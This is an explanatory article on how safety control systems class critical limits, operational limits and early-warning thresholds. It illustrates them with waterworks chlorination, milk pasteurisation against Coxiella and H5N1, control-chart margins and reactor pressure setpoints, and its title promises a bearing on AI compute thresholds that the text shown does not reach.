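# Critical limits, operational limits and early-warning thresholds, and where AI compute thresholds fit among them

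## What kinds of limit does a safety control system use?

A safety control system is the set of measurements, limits and planned responses that an operator uses to keep a hazardous process from causing harm. Food factories, waterworks, refineries and nuclear power stations all have one. The operator measures a temperature, pressure or concentration, compares the reading with a limit set in advance, and acts if the reading crosses that limit.

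A *critical limit* is a value beyond which the process may no longer be safe, so the operator must stop or correct it and hold back whatever it has produced. An *operational limit*, or operating limit, is stricter than the critical limit, so that operators adjust the process while it is still safe. An *early-warning indicator* is a measurement that tends to change before a process becomes unsafe but does not itself show that the process is unsafe. Its *indicator threshold* is the value at which someone must look more closely.

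Much of this vocabulary comes from food safety. In the 1960s the Pillsbury company, working with NASA and the US Army on meals for astronauts, developed the method now known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A producer using HACCP finds the few steps where it can control a hazard, sets limits on those steps and monitors them, instead of relying on tests of the finished product. Drinking-water suppliers later adopted a version called the water safety plan. *Water Safety Plans* (Davison, Howard and colleagues, 2005), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), describes this version.

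Laws on artificial intelligence now contain numerical thresholds too. Most are amounts of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To classify these thresholds, we need to know what each kind of limit commits people to. A waterworks is a convenient example because it uses all the kinds in one building.

### One waterworks

One example is a water treatment works that draws water from a river, filters it and disinfects it with chlorine. A pump adds a measured dose of chlorine. Some of it, called the chlorine demand, reacts with organic matter and other compounds in the water. The rest, called the free residual, disinfects the water. The limits therefore apply to the residual, not the dose, as Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) explains in *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, an appendix to its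 *Australian Drinking Water Guidelines*.

How much residual is enough depends on how long the chlorine has to act. Engineers multiply the two:

C.t = residual concentration (mg/L) × contact time (minutes)

NSW Health's *Critical Control Points for Drinking Water Management Systems* (2018) sets the critical limit for ordinary chlorine-sensitive germs at a C.t of 15 mg·min/L. If the water spends 30 minutes in the contact tank, the chlorine residual at the outlet must be at least 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 mg/L. According to the department, a plant below that limit has lost control of the process and "water quality is not guaranteed".

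NSW Health also uses a target value and an adjustment limit on the same scale. The target value represents good control, and the adjustment limit is the point at which operators must act to avoid reaching the critical limit. Each utility sets its own figures for both. Suppose this works aims for a residual of 1.0 mg/L and sets its adjustment limit (an operational limit in the terms used here) at 0.7 mg/L. Suppose also that the river water normally consumes 1.5 mg/L of chlorine, so the usual dose is 2.5 mg/L, and that the pump can deliver at most 3.5 mg/L.

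Heavy rain then washes more organic matter into the river, and demand rises to 2.0 mg/L. An automatic doser raises the dose to 3.0 mg/L, which keeps the residual at 1.0 mg/L. The water is still fine and the residual reading has not changed, but half of the pump's spare capacity is gone. Demand is therefore the early-warning indicator. If it keeps rising, the pump will reach its maximum dose, and any further increase in demand will lower the residual by the same amount.

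| Chlorine demand | Dose | Residual | Where the works stands | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mg/L | 2.5 mg/L | 1.0 mg/L | On target | Carry on |
| 2.0 mg/L | 3.0 mg/L | 1.0 mg/L | Indicator threshold | Find out why demand is rising |
| 2.8 mg/L | 3.5 mg/L | 0.7 mg/L | Operational limit | Slow the flow, start the backup doser |
| 3.0 mg/L | 3.5 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | Critical limit | Below this, stop or divert the supply and tell the health authority |

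Only the 0.5 comes from a regulator's figure; the other values are illustrations. A critical limit applies to a particular hazard under particular conditions, so even the 0.5 can change. If the town draws more water and the contact time drops to 20 minutes, the residual must be 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 mg/L. The works' adjustment limit of 0.7 is then below the critical limit and useless. If the water is warm enough to support *Naegleria fowleri*, an amoeba that causes a rare and usually fatal brain infection, NSW Health doubles the required C.t to 30. At 30 minutes' contact, the residual must then be 1.0 mg/L, so the old target becomes the new critical limit.

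Filtration, the step before chlorination, has published figures for both limits. The operator measures turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). NHMRC's *9.4.3 Critical limits at critical control points* gives an example with a target below 0.2 NTU for each filter and a critical limit of 0.5 NTU. Cloudiness at these levels is harmless in itself, but operators need to know whether the filter is letting through parasites such as *Cryptosporidium*, and turbidity is easier to measure. A quantity measured in place of another for this reason is called a *proxy*. NHMRC says turbidity is an imperfect measure of filter performance but the best practical one. A critical limit can therefore use a proxy, provided that someone has shown that the proxy follows the hazard closely enough.

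### The definitions in water and in food

WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) are the usual starting point for national water standards. Under them, suppliers set operational limits for every control measure, from chlorine dosers to fences. When a reading crosses an operational limit, the supplier applies "predetermined corrective actions", and must be able to detect the deviation and correct it in time to keep the water safe. Some control measures also have critical limits, "outside of which confidence in water safety would be lost". Crossing a critical limit usually requires urgent action, including immediately notifying the health authority. Both kinds of limit can be a maximum, a minimum, a range or an "envelope" of several measures taken together.

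WHO does not use these terms consistently, so a limit's name is a poor guide to its kind even within one organisation. The glossary of WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) defines a critical limit as "an operational limit that separates acceptable performance from unacceptable performance", and the manual advises setting critical limits so that corrective action comes before the water is unsafe. That is close to what the *Guidelines* call an operational limit. One of the manual's sample critical limits is a security fence in good condition with its gate locked, and the prescribed response to a breach is to repair the fence or gate within a day. A broken fence may be a warning, but it would rarely be a reason to stop drinking the water.

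The word "correction" also doesn't distinguish the two kinds of limit, because both of WHO's definitions call for it. NHMRC likewise wants corrective action after a breach of either a target criterion, its name for the inner limit, or a critical limit. Corrective actions include both increasing the disinfectant dose and shutting down the plant.

Food safety has clearer terms. In the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code that WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run jointly, a critical limit separates acceptable food from unacceptable food, and a failure to meet it is a deviation. After a deviation, the producer takes corrective action, which includes bringing the process back under control, setting aside the affected food, deciding what to do with it, and keeping the fault from happening again. If readings only drift towards the limit, the producer makes a process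 adjustment before a deviation occurs. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for seafood processors makes the same division and calls the inner value the operating limit. A cook who sees the temperature fall below the operating limit but stay above the critical limit turns up the heat and sells the batch as usual, whereas a fall below the critical limit means the cook also has to deal with fish that may be unsafe.

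The two cases differ in what happens to the product, and the same is true for water despite the shared word. NHMRC's *10.2.1 Short-term evaluation of operational monitoring* lists options for responding to each. After a missed target, the options involve work on the plant, such as backwashing a filter, reducing the flow or calibrating an instrument. After a breach of a critical limit, they also include measures for water already produced: holding it in the pipes for disposal, flushing the mains or advising the public to boil tap water. Water is harder to recall than fish, which is one reason waterworks use wide margins.

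### Five questions for classing a limit

Since names mislead, it is safer to class a limit by what follows when someone crosses it. Five questions do most of the work:

1. What does crossing the limit show?
2. What must happen next, and does that include dealing with what the process has already produced?
3. How fast must it happen?
4. Who must be told, and who may allow work to resume?
5. Does the number come from the hazard, from the normal variation of the process, or from the cost of false alarms?

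A breach of the outer limit shows that the operator has lost control, "probably resulting in an unacceptable health risk", as NHMRC puts it. A missed target shows that the state of the system has changed and may be the start of a trend. Crossing an indicator threshold is even weaker evidence of a problem. For example, laboratories screen drinking water for total alpha and beta radiation, and WHO states that a result above the screening value does not indicate any immediate risk to health. Such a result should lead to further investigation of which radioactive substances are present and what risk they pose. That investigation may well find that the water is safe.

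WHO recommends that suppliers grade their incident plans by alert level, from a "minor early warning" that requires only additional investigation to emergencies that need the public health authorities. A limit that triggers only an investigation cannot be a critical limit, whatever it is called, because the process keeps running and releasing its output.

NHMRC wants operators to act immediately on a missed target as well as on a breached critical limit, so the speed of the response distinguishes the two less than one would expect. The difference lies more in what operators do. They inspect a filter that stays above 0.2 NTU and may backwash it, but they take a filter above 0.5 NTU off line until it is back within specification. Some plants connect the alarm at the outer limit to an automatic shutdown, which leaves no room for judgement.

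Reporting rules separate the kinds of limit more clearly. Under the Australian guidelines, the operator generally need not tell the regulator about a missed target if the correction keeps the process within the critical limit, but must report a breach of the critical limit immediately. A note in NHMRC's *A1.7 Critical control points* uses this distinction to identify critical steps, by asking whether a failure would create a potentially unacceptable health risk and require an immediate call to the health regulator. Needing permission to resume is even stronger evidence that a limit is critical, though not every field requires it. A waterworks can usually return a filter to service once the readings are good, but an American nuclear plant that has exceeded a safety limit may not restart without its regulator's authorisation.

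Researchers derive the C.t of 15 from the hazard itself, by exposing microbes to chlorine at known concentrations, temperatures and acidity and measuring how many survive. The works' limit of 0.7 mg/L has to be below the normal fluctuation of the residual around 1.0, or operators would be adjusting all day, and far enough above 0.5 to leave them time to act. An indicator threshold depends mainly on how many false alarms people will accept in exchange for early warning of real problems.

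In practice, concern about false alarms affects even critical limits. These limits often have a delay, so the reading must stay bad for a set period before the alarm sounds. NHMRC warns that if the delay is too short, staff come to ignore the alarm or switch it off, and if it is too long, consumers receive a lot of water of doubtful quality. The hazard should still determine the value of the limit, with the delay allowing for imperfect instruments.

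The quantity an operator measures does not decide the kind of limit, so none of the five questions is about it. Turbidity, for example, has a target of 0.2 NTU and a critical limit of 0.5 NTU at the filter outlet. NSW Health sets a critical limit of 1 NTU at the point of chlorination, and WHO suggests 5 NTU after a pipe repair. In the river upstream, a rise in turbidity after rain is an early warning. The measurement is the same in each case, but what people have undertaken to do about it differs.

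### Validation, monitoring and verification

A water treatment works can keep to a limit that does nothing about the hazard. NHMRC notes that chlorine does not inactivate *Cryptosporidium* at concentrations people can safely drink. The works could hold its chlorine residual at 1.0 mg/L all year, never breach a limit, and still deliver the parasite to the whole town if the filters failed.

*Validation* means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on a limit, that keeping to it controls the hazard. WHO describes it as an intensive investigation, typically done when a supplier builds or rebuilds a system. It begins with scientific literature, manufacturers' specifications and historical data, as far as they apply to the local water, and may go on to tests on a pilot plant. Because validation is not part of daily operation, it can use slow, expensive tests. For example, engineers can test whether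 a filter removes viruses by measuring how well it removes coliphages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

Simple control measures also need validation, and they can fail it. In an example from WHO's manual, a fence is supposed to keep livestock away from a river intake. The team inspects it and finds dung on the ground and gaps wide enough for smaller animals. Counts of the gut bacterium *E. coli* have also been high at the intake when they were not high upstream. The team records the fence as ineffective in practice, though fences can work in general. Validation can also go out of date. The same manual describes a flood wall that was high enough for every flood on record. Hydrologists expect future floods to overtop it, so the team records it as effective now but ineffective in the future.

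*Monitoring* means measuring, during operation, whether the process is staying within its limits. It has to be quick. Tests for pathogens are of little use because the water has usually reached consumers before the laboratory has a result. A chlorine meter gives continuous readings, which is the practical reason for setting limits on chlorine when the real concern is disease.

*Verification* is a check afterwards, by other means, that the whole system works as intended. For water, it typically consists of audits of the water safety plan and tests for faecal bacteria, which stand in for a wider range of germs. The supplier may do some of this, but an independent surveillance agency should do it as well. Samples are few compared with meter readings. By WHO's formula, a city of 200,000 people needs at least 12 samples a year for every 10,000 inhabitants plus another 120, for a total of 360,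 or about one a day. WHO also warns that many people may already have been exposed by the time a test detects contamination, so suppliers cannot rely on testing the finished water alone.

A critical limit needs full validation, because everyone downstream will take a reading within it as assurance that the product is safe. Weaker evidence is enough for an indicator threshold, as long as a validated critical limit is also in place. The indicator only has to tend to change before trouble arrives, and an error in the threshold would lead to an unnecessary inquiry or a missed chance to start one early.

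### Names in different fields

Roughly the same distinctions appear elsewhere under other names. Australian waterworks use one number, the target criterion, as both a warning and a signal to make adjustments. Makers of sterile medicines compare microbe counts from their clean rooms and water systems with two numbers. They derive the *alert level* largely from past readings, and exceeding it calls for scrutiny. Exceeding the *action level* calls for an investigation and any correction it supports. Whether a batch may be sold also depends on other things, including the product's specification, so the action level is an inner limit despite its strong name. American nuclear regulation divides the inner limits further, into settings at which equipment intervenes automatically and conditions the plant must meet to keep running.

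| Field | Critical limit | Operational limit | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Critical limit | Operating limit | Trend towards loss of control |
| Drinking water, WHO | Critical limit | Operational limit | Early-warning alert level; screening value |
| Drinking water, Australia | Critical limit | Target criterion; adjustment limit | Target criterion |
| Medicines manufacture | Product specification | Action level | Alert level |
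| Nuclear power, United States | Safety limit | Limiting safety system setting; limiting condition for operation | Performance-indicator threshold |

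## How is a critical limit set and checked?

Pasteurisation heats milk or another food enough to kill the germs that cause disease, without making it sterile. In most large dairies, milk flows continuously through a heater and then through a pipe called the holding tube, where it must stay at 72 °C or more for at least 15 seconds. This temperature and time together are a critical limit, because milk that misses either may be unsafe to drink. The American model milk ordinance, as it appears in the Montana Department of Livestock's *PMO Grade A Plants*, requires dairies with a HACCP system to manage pasteurisation as a critical control point.

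The numbers rest largely on experiments with one bacterium in the 1950s. Researchers have tested them again since, most recently against bird flu.

### The organism and the reduction

Raw milk can carry many pathogens, and a dairy cannot run a separate process for each. The pasteurisation rule is therefore designed around the one that survives heat best, on the reasoning that whatever kills it will also kill the rest. The Codex Alimentarius treats *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, as the most heat-resistant milk pathogen among those that do not form spores. According to *Inactivation Kinetics of Coxiella burnetii During High-Temperature Short-Time Pasteurization of Milk* (Wittwer, Hammer and colleagues, 2022), the Codex requires pasteurisation to reduce it by at least 5 logs. Each log is a tenfold reduction, so at most one bacterium in every 100,000 survives.

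The history of the five begins around 1950, when researchers in California isolated live *C. burnetii* from milk that had received the recommended minimum pasteurisation. The state's public health director asked what time and temperature would eliminate it. Enright, Sadler and Thomas described the resulting study in the *Journal of Milk and Food Technology* (1956). They first had to find out how many of the bacteria milk might contain, because too high an estimate might lead to heating that spoiled the flavour, and too low an estimate might leave the milk unsafe.

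They measured contamination in infective doses, one dose being the smallest amount that would infect a guinea pig. In one infected herd, 18 of 137 cows were shedding the bacterium, and the worst samples contained 1,000 doses in 2 mL of milk. A cow that the team infected through the teat produced 10,000 doses per mL. Because they had not tested every breed and some cows might shed more, they tested heating against 100,000 doses, ten times the highest figure. According to Wittwer and colleagues, the heat treatments achieved at least a 5-log (100,000-fold) reduction, and the Codex later adopted that result as its standard. The 5-log requirement therefore began as an estimate of the most contaminated milk, multiplied by ten.

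### From survival data to a time and a temperature

At a steady temperature, heat kills roughly the same proportion of bacteria in each second. If the first three seconds kill 90%, the next three kill 90% of those that remain. The time needed for one such tenfold fall is the D-value, or decimal reduction time, and it gives the reduction for any holding time:

log reduction = t / D

Here t is the holding time and D is the D-value at the holding temperature, both in seconds. Hotter milk has a shorter D-value. The z-value is the rise in temperature that cuts D to a tenth, so a D-value measured at one temperature can be converted to another:

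D(T) = D(ref) × 10^((T(ref) − T) / z)

D(T) is the D-value at temperature T, D(ref) is the D-value measured at a reference temperature T(ref), and z is in degrees.

As an illustration with made-up values, suppose that D is 3 seconds at 72 °C and z is 5 °C. Holding the milk for 15 seconds then gives these results:

| Temperature | D | Log reduction in 15 seconds | Survivors from 100,000 | Time needed for 5 logs |
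|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 7.5 s | 2.0 | about 1,000 | 38 s |
| 71 °C | 4.8 s | 3.2 | about 70 | 24 s |
| 72 °C | 3.0 s | 5.0 | 1 | 15 s |
| 73 °C | 1.9 s | 7.9 | about 0.001 | 9.5 s |

Heating to one degree below the limit leaves about seventy times as many bacteria alive. Stopping one second early has a much smaller effect, since 14 seconds at 72 °C still achieves a 4.7-log reduction, or about two survivors per 100,000 bacteria.

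Enright and colleagues could take accurate readings between 141 and 151 °F (about 61 to 66 °C), but they had no sampling device quick enough for the few seconds that matter at higher temperatures. They drew a line through their results and extended it to 161 °F (71.7 °C), which gave a minimum killing time of 9.8 seconds. Adding two standard deviations as a safety margin raised this to 15.4 seconds. The recommended standard for continuous plants was already 161 °F for 15 seconds, so the experiments supported the existing rule to within half a second.

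The older method, in which a dairy heats a whole vat of milk for 30 minutes, did worse. At the recommended 143 °F, the bacteria took 33 minutes to die, or 46 with the safety margin. At 145 °F, only two degrees hotter, they took 18 minutes, or 25 with the margin, which is within the 30 minutes. California's *Food and Agricultural Code section 34001* now requires 145 °F for 30 minutes or 161 °F for 15 seconds. For products with more fat than milk or with added sweetener, it raises the vat temperature to 150 °F. *A Probably Minor Role for Land-Applied Goat Manure* points out that the metric versions, 63 °C and 72 °C, are rounded up, which adds a little safety.

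The two legal combinations also fit the formula. Raising the temperature from 63 °C to 72 °C cuts the required time from 1,800 seconds to 15, a factor of 120, which corresponds to a z-value of about 4.3 °C. The killing times that Enright's team calculated give the same z-value.

An extended line still needs a test at the temperatures dairies use. The team ran contaminated milk through a commercial continuous pasteuriser at 15 temperatures between 155.5 and 163 °F. The boundary between survival and death fell close to the recommended standard, and one sample on the supposedly safe side of it still held live bacteria. But the milk mistakenly contained 10 to 100 times as many bacteria as planned, which made the test harsher than intended. The team concluded that the results strongly supported 161 °F for 15 seconds.

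Wittwer and colleagues repeated the exercise with modern equipment and known strains. They added six strains from German cattle, sheep and goats to 24-litre lots of sterilised milk and ran the milk through a pilot-scale pasteuriser. With a 20-second hold, none of the bacteria died at 57.5 °C, and the team could find none alive at 68 °C or above. In one run with a cattle strain, D was 14.3 seconds at 62.5 °C and z was 9.9 °C. D is therefore 1.43 seconds at 72.4 °C, 9.9 degrees hotter, and a 15-second hold gives a reduction of 15 ÷ 1.43, or about 10.5 logs, more than twice what the Codex requires.

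This result also depends on extending a straight line beyond the measured temperatures, since the team measured D-values only from 60 to 65 °C. The line fitted the data well within that range. The team argue that any bend at higher temperatures would lead them to underestimate the killing, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The new data still improve on the old. A later re-analysis of the 1950s experiments put the reduction between 4.7 and 8 logs, so those experiments alone could not rule out a reduction slightly below five logs.

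### Why the limit is in degrees and seconds

Living bacteria are the hazard, but dairies, like waterworks, cannot count them in time to act. Wittwer's team had to wait seven days for colonies to grow. Enright's team tested for surviving bacteria by injecting samples into guinea pigs, and the tests took so long that they revealed a dilution mistake only after the experiment ended. *Hazard Analysis Critical Control Points (HACCP)*, by Newslow and Schmidt, rules out ordinary microbial tests for monitoring because results often take days.

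Testing the finished product would miss a lot of contamination even if the results were instant. In *Beyond HACCP* (Food Safety Magazine, 2002), food-safety consultant Frank Bryan explains that if 1% of the packages in a batch are contaminated, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one. Each sample has a 99% chance of missing, so the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A thermometer in the pipe checks all the milk that flows past it and gives its reading at once.

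Temperature and time are therefore proxies for the number of surviving bacteria. They are unusually good proxies because heat kills the bacteria and researchers have measured how quickly.

Dairies do have one quick test of the milk itself. Raw milk contains an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that pasteurisation destroys, so finding it in finished milk shows that something went wrong. The test is useful for verification but can't replace the limit, because only badly underheated milk fails it. Enright and colleagues found no enzyme in milk that left the holding tube above 158 °F, which is three degrees below the standard.

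### When the milk is too cool

At the end of the holding tube, the milk passes a temperature sensor and then reaches a valve called the flow-diversion device. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the valve lets milk through only if it has reached the preset temperature of 72 °C at the sensor. Cooler milk returns to the tank that feeds the heater, to be heated again. The diversion is automatic, so keeping underheated milk out of bottles doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem or deciding what to do. Dairies run a little hotter than the limit to avoid constant diversions.

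The speed of the pump and the length and width of the tube determine how long the milk takes to pass through, and nothing in the tube measures the 15 seconds directly. According to Newslow and Schmidt, a dairy can monitor temperature alone if an official has sealed its pump at a fixed speed, but it must also monitor time if the flow can vary. Under the Alabama code, the health officer tests the equipment, though at dairies with a listed HACCP system, qualified company staff whom the officer accepts can test it instead.

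A recorder charts the temperature continuously, and in Newslow and Schmidt's sample plan the operator checks and signs the chart every two hours. The record matters most when the automatic protection fails. If the valve sticks open, or a calibration check shows that the thermometer has been reading two degrees too high, underheated milk may already be in storage or in cartons. The dairy has to work out from the chart when the fault began, hold everything it has made since the last time it can show the process was sound, and either pasteurise that milk again or destroy it. It also has to repair the fault before it resumes production. Because it can reprocess milk, a dairy can recover from a breach more cheaply than a waterworks can.

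### Testing the limit against bird flu

In March 2024, US authorities reported that H5N1, a dangerous strain of bird flu, had infected dairy cattle. Raw milk from sick cows contained large amounts of live virus. The pasteurisation limit was set to kill a bacterium, and nobody had published a test of it against bird flu virus in milk. Experience with heated egg products suggested that pasteurisation would also kill the virus in milk.

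The first laboratory tests disagreed. One group found that 15 seconds at 72 °C reduced the virus by 4.5 logs, but some virus survived in heavily contaminated samples. Another found a 4-log reduction in five seconds but still detected live virus at 20 seconds. A third found no live virus after 15 seconds. The results also depended on the detection method. *The Thermal Stability of Influenza Viruses in Milk* describes heated samples in which tests in cell cultures detected no live virus but tests in chicken eggs did.

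All three groups had heated small tubes of milk in a laboratory machine designed for DNA work, which is a poor model of a dairy. *The efficacy and safety of high-pressure processing of food* reviews older work on *Brucella*, another milk-borne bacterium, that shows how much difference the equipment can make. In glass tubes in a water bath, a minute at 72 °C reduced the bacteria by only 3.3 logs. In a device that simulated a continuous pasteuriser, five seconds at the same temperature killed all of them, from a starting level of 6.6 logs.

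Scientists at the US Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore set up a more realistic test. In *Inactivation of highly pathogenic avian influenza virus with high temperature short time*, Spackman, Anderson and colleagues examined how much live virus reaches dairies and whether a continuous pasteuriser destroys it.

For the first part, they tested 275 samples from bulk milk tanks on farms in four affected states. Genetic tests found traces of influenza virus in 158 of them, and 39 contained live virus. The team measured live virus in egg infectious doses. One dose is the amount that infects half of the eggs injected with it. A typical positive sample held about 3,000 doses per mL, and the highest held about 2 million. The team sampled mainly in regions with known outbreaks, so the figures describe contaminated farms, not the national milk supply.

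For the second part, they added virus to fresh whole milk, about 5 million doses per mL on average, and pumped it through a pilot-scale pasteuriser inside a high-security laboratory. They ran the machine at two speeds. At the slower speed, the fastest-moving milk spent 15 seconds in the holding tube, the legal minimum, and the average time was 18 seconds. (Commercial plants also apply the 15-second minimum to the fastest milk, which they time with salt solution.) At the higher speed, the fastest milk spent 7.5 seconds in the tube. The team ran five trials at the slower speed and four at the higher, and took samples before and after the holding tube.

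They found no live virus in any sample, even in milk that had gone through the heater but had not yet entered the holding tube, so heating alone had reduced the virus by at least 5.8 logs. They also found none in the milk from the faster runs, even though the phosphatase test correctly showed that this milk was underheated.

The paper's figure of a reduction of more than 12 logs is an estimate, because an experiment that starts with fewer than 7 logs of virus cannot show a 12-log reduction. The team calculated that the milk took 7.2 seconds to warm from 63 °C to 72.5 °C in the heater, and attributed the whole 5.8-log reduction they demonstrated to those seconds. The holding tube keeps milk at the full temperature for about twice as long, so they reasoned that it would achieve at least twice the reduction. This reasoning is sensible, and it is cautious in that the milk spent most of the 7.2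 seconds at lower temperatures. For the dirtiest farms, though, the assurance depends partly on the estimate, because the worst tank held 6.3 logs of virus, slightly more than the reduction the team could demonstrate.

Spackman and colleagues list other gaps. They used laboratory-grown virus because they could not get enough naturally infected milk, but earlier studies of foot-and-mouth disease found that virus from infected cows withstood heat better than virus added to milk. They also tested only whole milk, and fat can protect a virus, so cream might need more heat. However, the FDA separately tested 297 dairy products from shops and found no live virus in any, according to CIDRAP's *More evidence pasteurization inactivates H5N1 avian flu virus in milk*.

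Later work mostly agrees. *Thermal inactivation spectrum of influenza A H5N1 virus in raw milk* reports that every heat treatment tested, including pasteurisation, reduced the virus by 5 to 6 logs, except ten minutes at 50 °C, which is well short of pasteurisation. *Pasteurisation temperatures effectively inactivate influenza A viruses in milk* reports tests on several human, bird and cattle influenza viruses, in which infectivity became undetectable before 15 seconds at 72 °C or 30 minutes at 63 °C. However, Caceres, Gay and colleagues (2024) found in *Influenza A(H5N1) Virus Resilience in Milk after Thermal Inactivation* that influenza viruses in milk withstood pasteurisation-like temperatures under certain conditions. Because the heating equipment affects such results so much, the continuous-flow trials and the clean shop samples deserve more weight for ordinary milk, though neither settles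 the question for cream.

### How much of the line is convention?

Nothing special happens at 72 °C. With the illustrative values used earlier, milk at 71.9 °C gets a 4.8-log reduction instead of 5, yet the valve sends it back as if it were raw. The limit also depends on several choices people made. Enright's team could have allowed for twenty times the worst contamination they had seen, or added three standard deviations instead of two. They accepted a 15-second rule when their own calculation gave 15.4.

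The choice of *C. burnetii* for the pasteurization rule is also open to question. The bacterium was chosen because it survives heat, regardless of how much milk-borne illness it causes. It is common in raw milk, but most people who catch it breathe in contaminated dust or droplets. *Transmission of Coxiella burnetii by ingestion in mice* describes human infection through swallowing as controversial.

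Since modern pasteurisers far exceed the 5-log requirement, Wittwer and colleagues suggest that dairies could use less heat, which would save energy and might improve the taste. They put the lowest workable temperature just above 68 °C, but their data support a more cautious figure. For the cattle strain in the run described earlier, the formula gives only about 3.8 logs at 68 °C, and they acknowledge that this strain barely exceeded 5 logs at 70 °C. They also accept that tougher strains may exist. There seems to be some room below 72 °C, but perhaps only a degree or two.

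The usual defence of a firm limit is that people and machines have to act on it. A diversion valve is either open or closed, and an operator cannot judge each batch on its merits because the bacteria count for that day's milk arrives a week late. Diverting milk also costs money, so a dairy that could argue for accepting milk at 71.9 °C would soon argue for 71.5 °C. With a fixed number, the operator, the inspector and the company's managers all know in advance when milk will be diverted.

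This defence justifies having a limit, but only evidence can justify its value. Convention can shift the limit by a few degrees at most. All of Wittwer's bacteria survived 20 seconds at 57.5 °C, but there were no detectable survivors after 20 seconds at 68 °C. A limit of 60 °C would be wrong even if everyone agreed on it. The old vat rule was precise, official and widely followed, but it left live bacteria in the milk.

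Even a sound limit does not protect against a hazard it was not set for, as with chlorine and *Cryptosporidium*. Bryan gives the example of pork. A published cooking rule may be designed to kill a parasitic worm, but Salmonella bacteria withstand more heat, so large numbers of them in the meat may survive.

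## How far inside a critical limit should action begin?

The temperature in a working pasteuriser always fluctuates slightly, so a dairy that aimed for exactly the critical limit of 72 °C would divert its milk about half the time. The gap between the target and the critical limit has to cover the ordinary variation of the process, the error in the instruments, and the time that people or machines take to respond. If the gap is larger than it needs to be, the plant wastes heat, chlorine or electricity, and may shut down when nothing is wrong.

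### Ordinary variation

Suppose that the milk leaving the holding tube varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The standard deviation measures spread: if the variation follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. To find how often the milk will be too cool, the dairy works out how many standard deviations separate the target from the limit:

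k = (target − critical limit) / standard deviation

With a target of 72.5 °C, k is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67, and the milk falls below 72 °C about 5% of the time, so the dairy would divert milk for nearly an hour in a 20-hour working day. Raising the target to 73 °C increases k to 3.33 and cuts the time below 72 °C to about 0.04%, or about half a minute of diversion a day.

Steadier equipment has the same effect as a higher target. If the dairy buys a better controller and halves the standard deviation to 0.15 °C, it can aim for 72.5 °C and still fall below the limit only 0.04% of the time. Operators who want to run close to a limit therefore usually start by reducing variation.

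The calculation covers only ordinary fluctuations, so the 0.04% is a fair guide to how much milk the dairy will divert in normal running. It is a poor guide to the risk of a serious failure, such as a broken steam valve, because the bell curve gives no estimate of how often valves break.

### Control charts

Operators also want to know when the process has changed, for instance because deposits are building up in the heater. Many use a control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. They plot each reading in order and draw lines at a fixed number of standard deviations above and below the average. A reading outside the lines suggests that something other than ordinary variation caused it.

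In a process that has not changed, about 1 reading in 22 falls outside lines at two standard deviations, and about 1 in 370 falls outside lines at three. These are the false-alarm rates. A dairy that plots a reading every five minutes would get about 11 false alarms in a 20-hour day from the narrower lines, and about one every 31 hours from the wider ones. (Both figures assume that each reading is independent of the last. Real temperatures drift, so the alarms would come in clusters.)

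Wider lines also take longer to show a real change. Suppose deposits lower the average from 73 °C to 72.7 °C. With lines at two standard deviations, the dairy would wait about 6 readings, or half an hour, for an alarm. With lines at three, it would wait about 44 readings, or more than three and a half hours. During that time about 1% of the milk would be too cool, so the diversion valve would have to divert milk much more often than usual. A common compromise is to treat the line at two standard deviations as a warning and the line at three as a signal to act.

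This calculation does not use the critical limit of 72 °C. The lines come entirely from the dairy's own past readings, so they show how the process usually runs, not whether the milk is safe. A badly set pasteuriser that averaged 70 °C with the same spread would have its outer lines at 69.1 and 70.9 °C, and its readings would normally stay between them while every carton was underheated. Another that ran at 76 °C and slipped to 75 °C would set off alarms although its milk was safe. Erratic equipment also gets wider lines. With an average of 73 °C and a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, the lower line is at 71.2 °C, which is below the critical limit. A control limit can therefore serve as an indicator threshold or help to set an operational limit, but it cannot replace a critical limit.

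### Error and delay

A thermometer that reads 0.2 °C too high uses up 0.2 °C of the margin without anyone noticing. Delay uses up more when the process is changing quickly, and the amount is easy to estimate:

room for the response = rate of change × time to respond

If a weak steam supply lets the milk cool by 0.2 °C a minute and an operator needs two minutes to restore it, the milk will lose 0.4 °C before it starts to recover. The alarm therefore has to sound at 72 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 72.6 °C on the display. To keep ordinary variation from setting it off often, the dairy might put its target three standard deviations higher, at 73.5 °C. The total margin is then 1.5 °C, including 0.9 °C for variation.

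A dairy can accept less than this, because the diversion valve will keep the milk out of cartons if the operator reacts too slowly. Engineers make the same calculations far more formally where a failure would be much worse than having to reheat a tank of milk.

### One reactor's pressures

A pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power reactor, keeps its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that the water stays liquid at around 300 °C. Pressure that is too high could break the vessel or pipes, while pressure that is too low could let the water boil and leave the fuel poorly cooled. An automatic system monitors the pressure and can shut down, or *trip*, the reactor in either case.

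*Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) lists the recommended settings for Beaver Valley Unit 2, a Westinghouse reactor in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the safety limit for reactors of this design in its model operating rules, *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*. The figures below are in pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure.

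| Pressure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2,235 psi | Normal running |
| 2,375 psi | Trip setting: the reactor shuts down automatically |
| 2,379 psi | Allowable value: the highest trip setting that passes a routine test |
| 2,405 psi | Analytical limit: the accident analysis assumes that the trip begins by this point |
| 2,735 psi | Safety limit |

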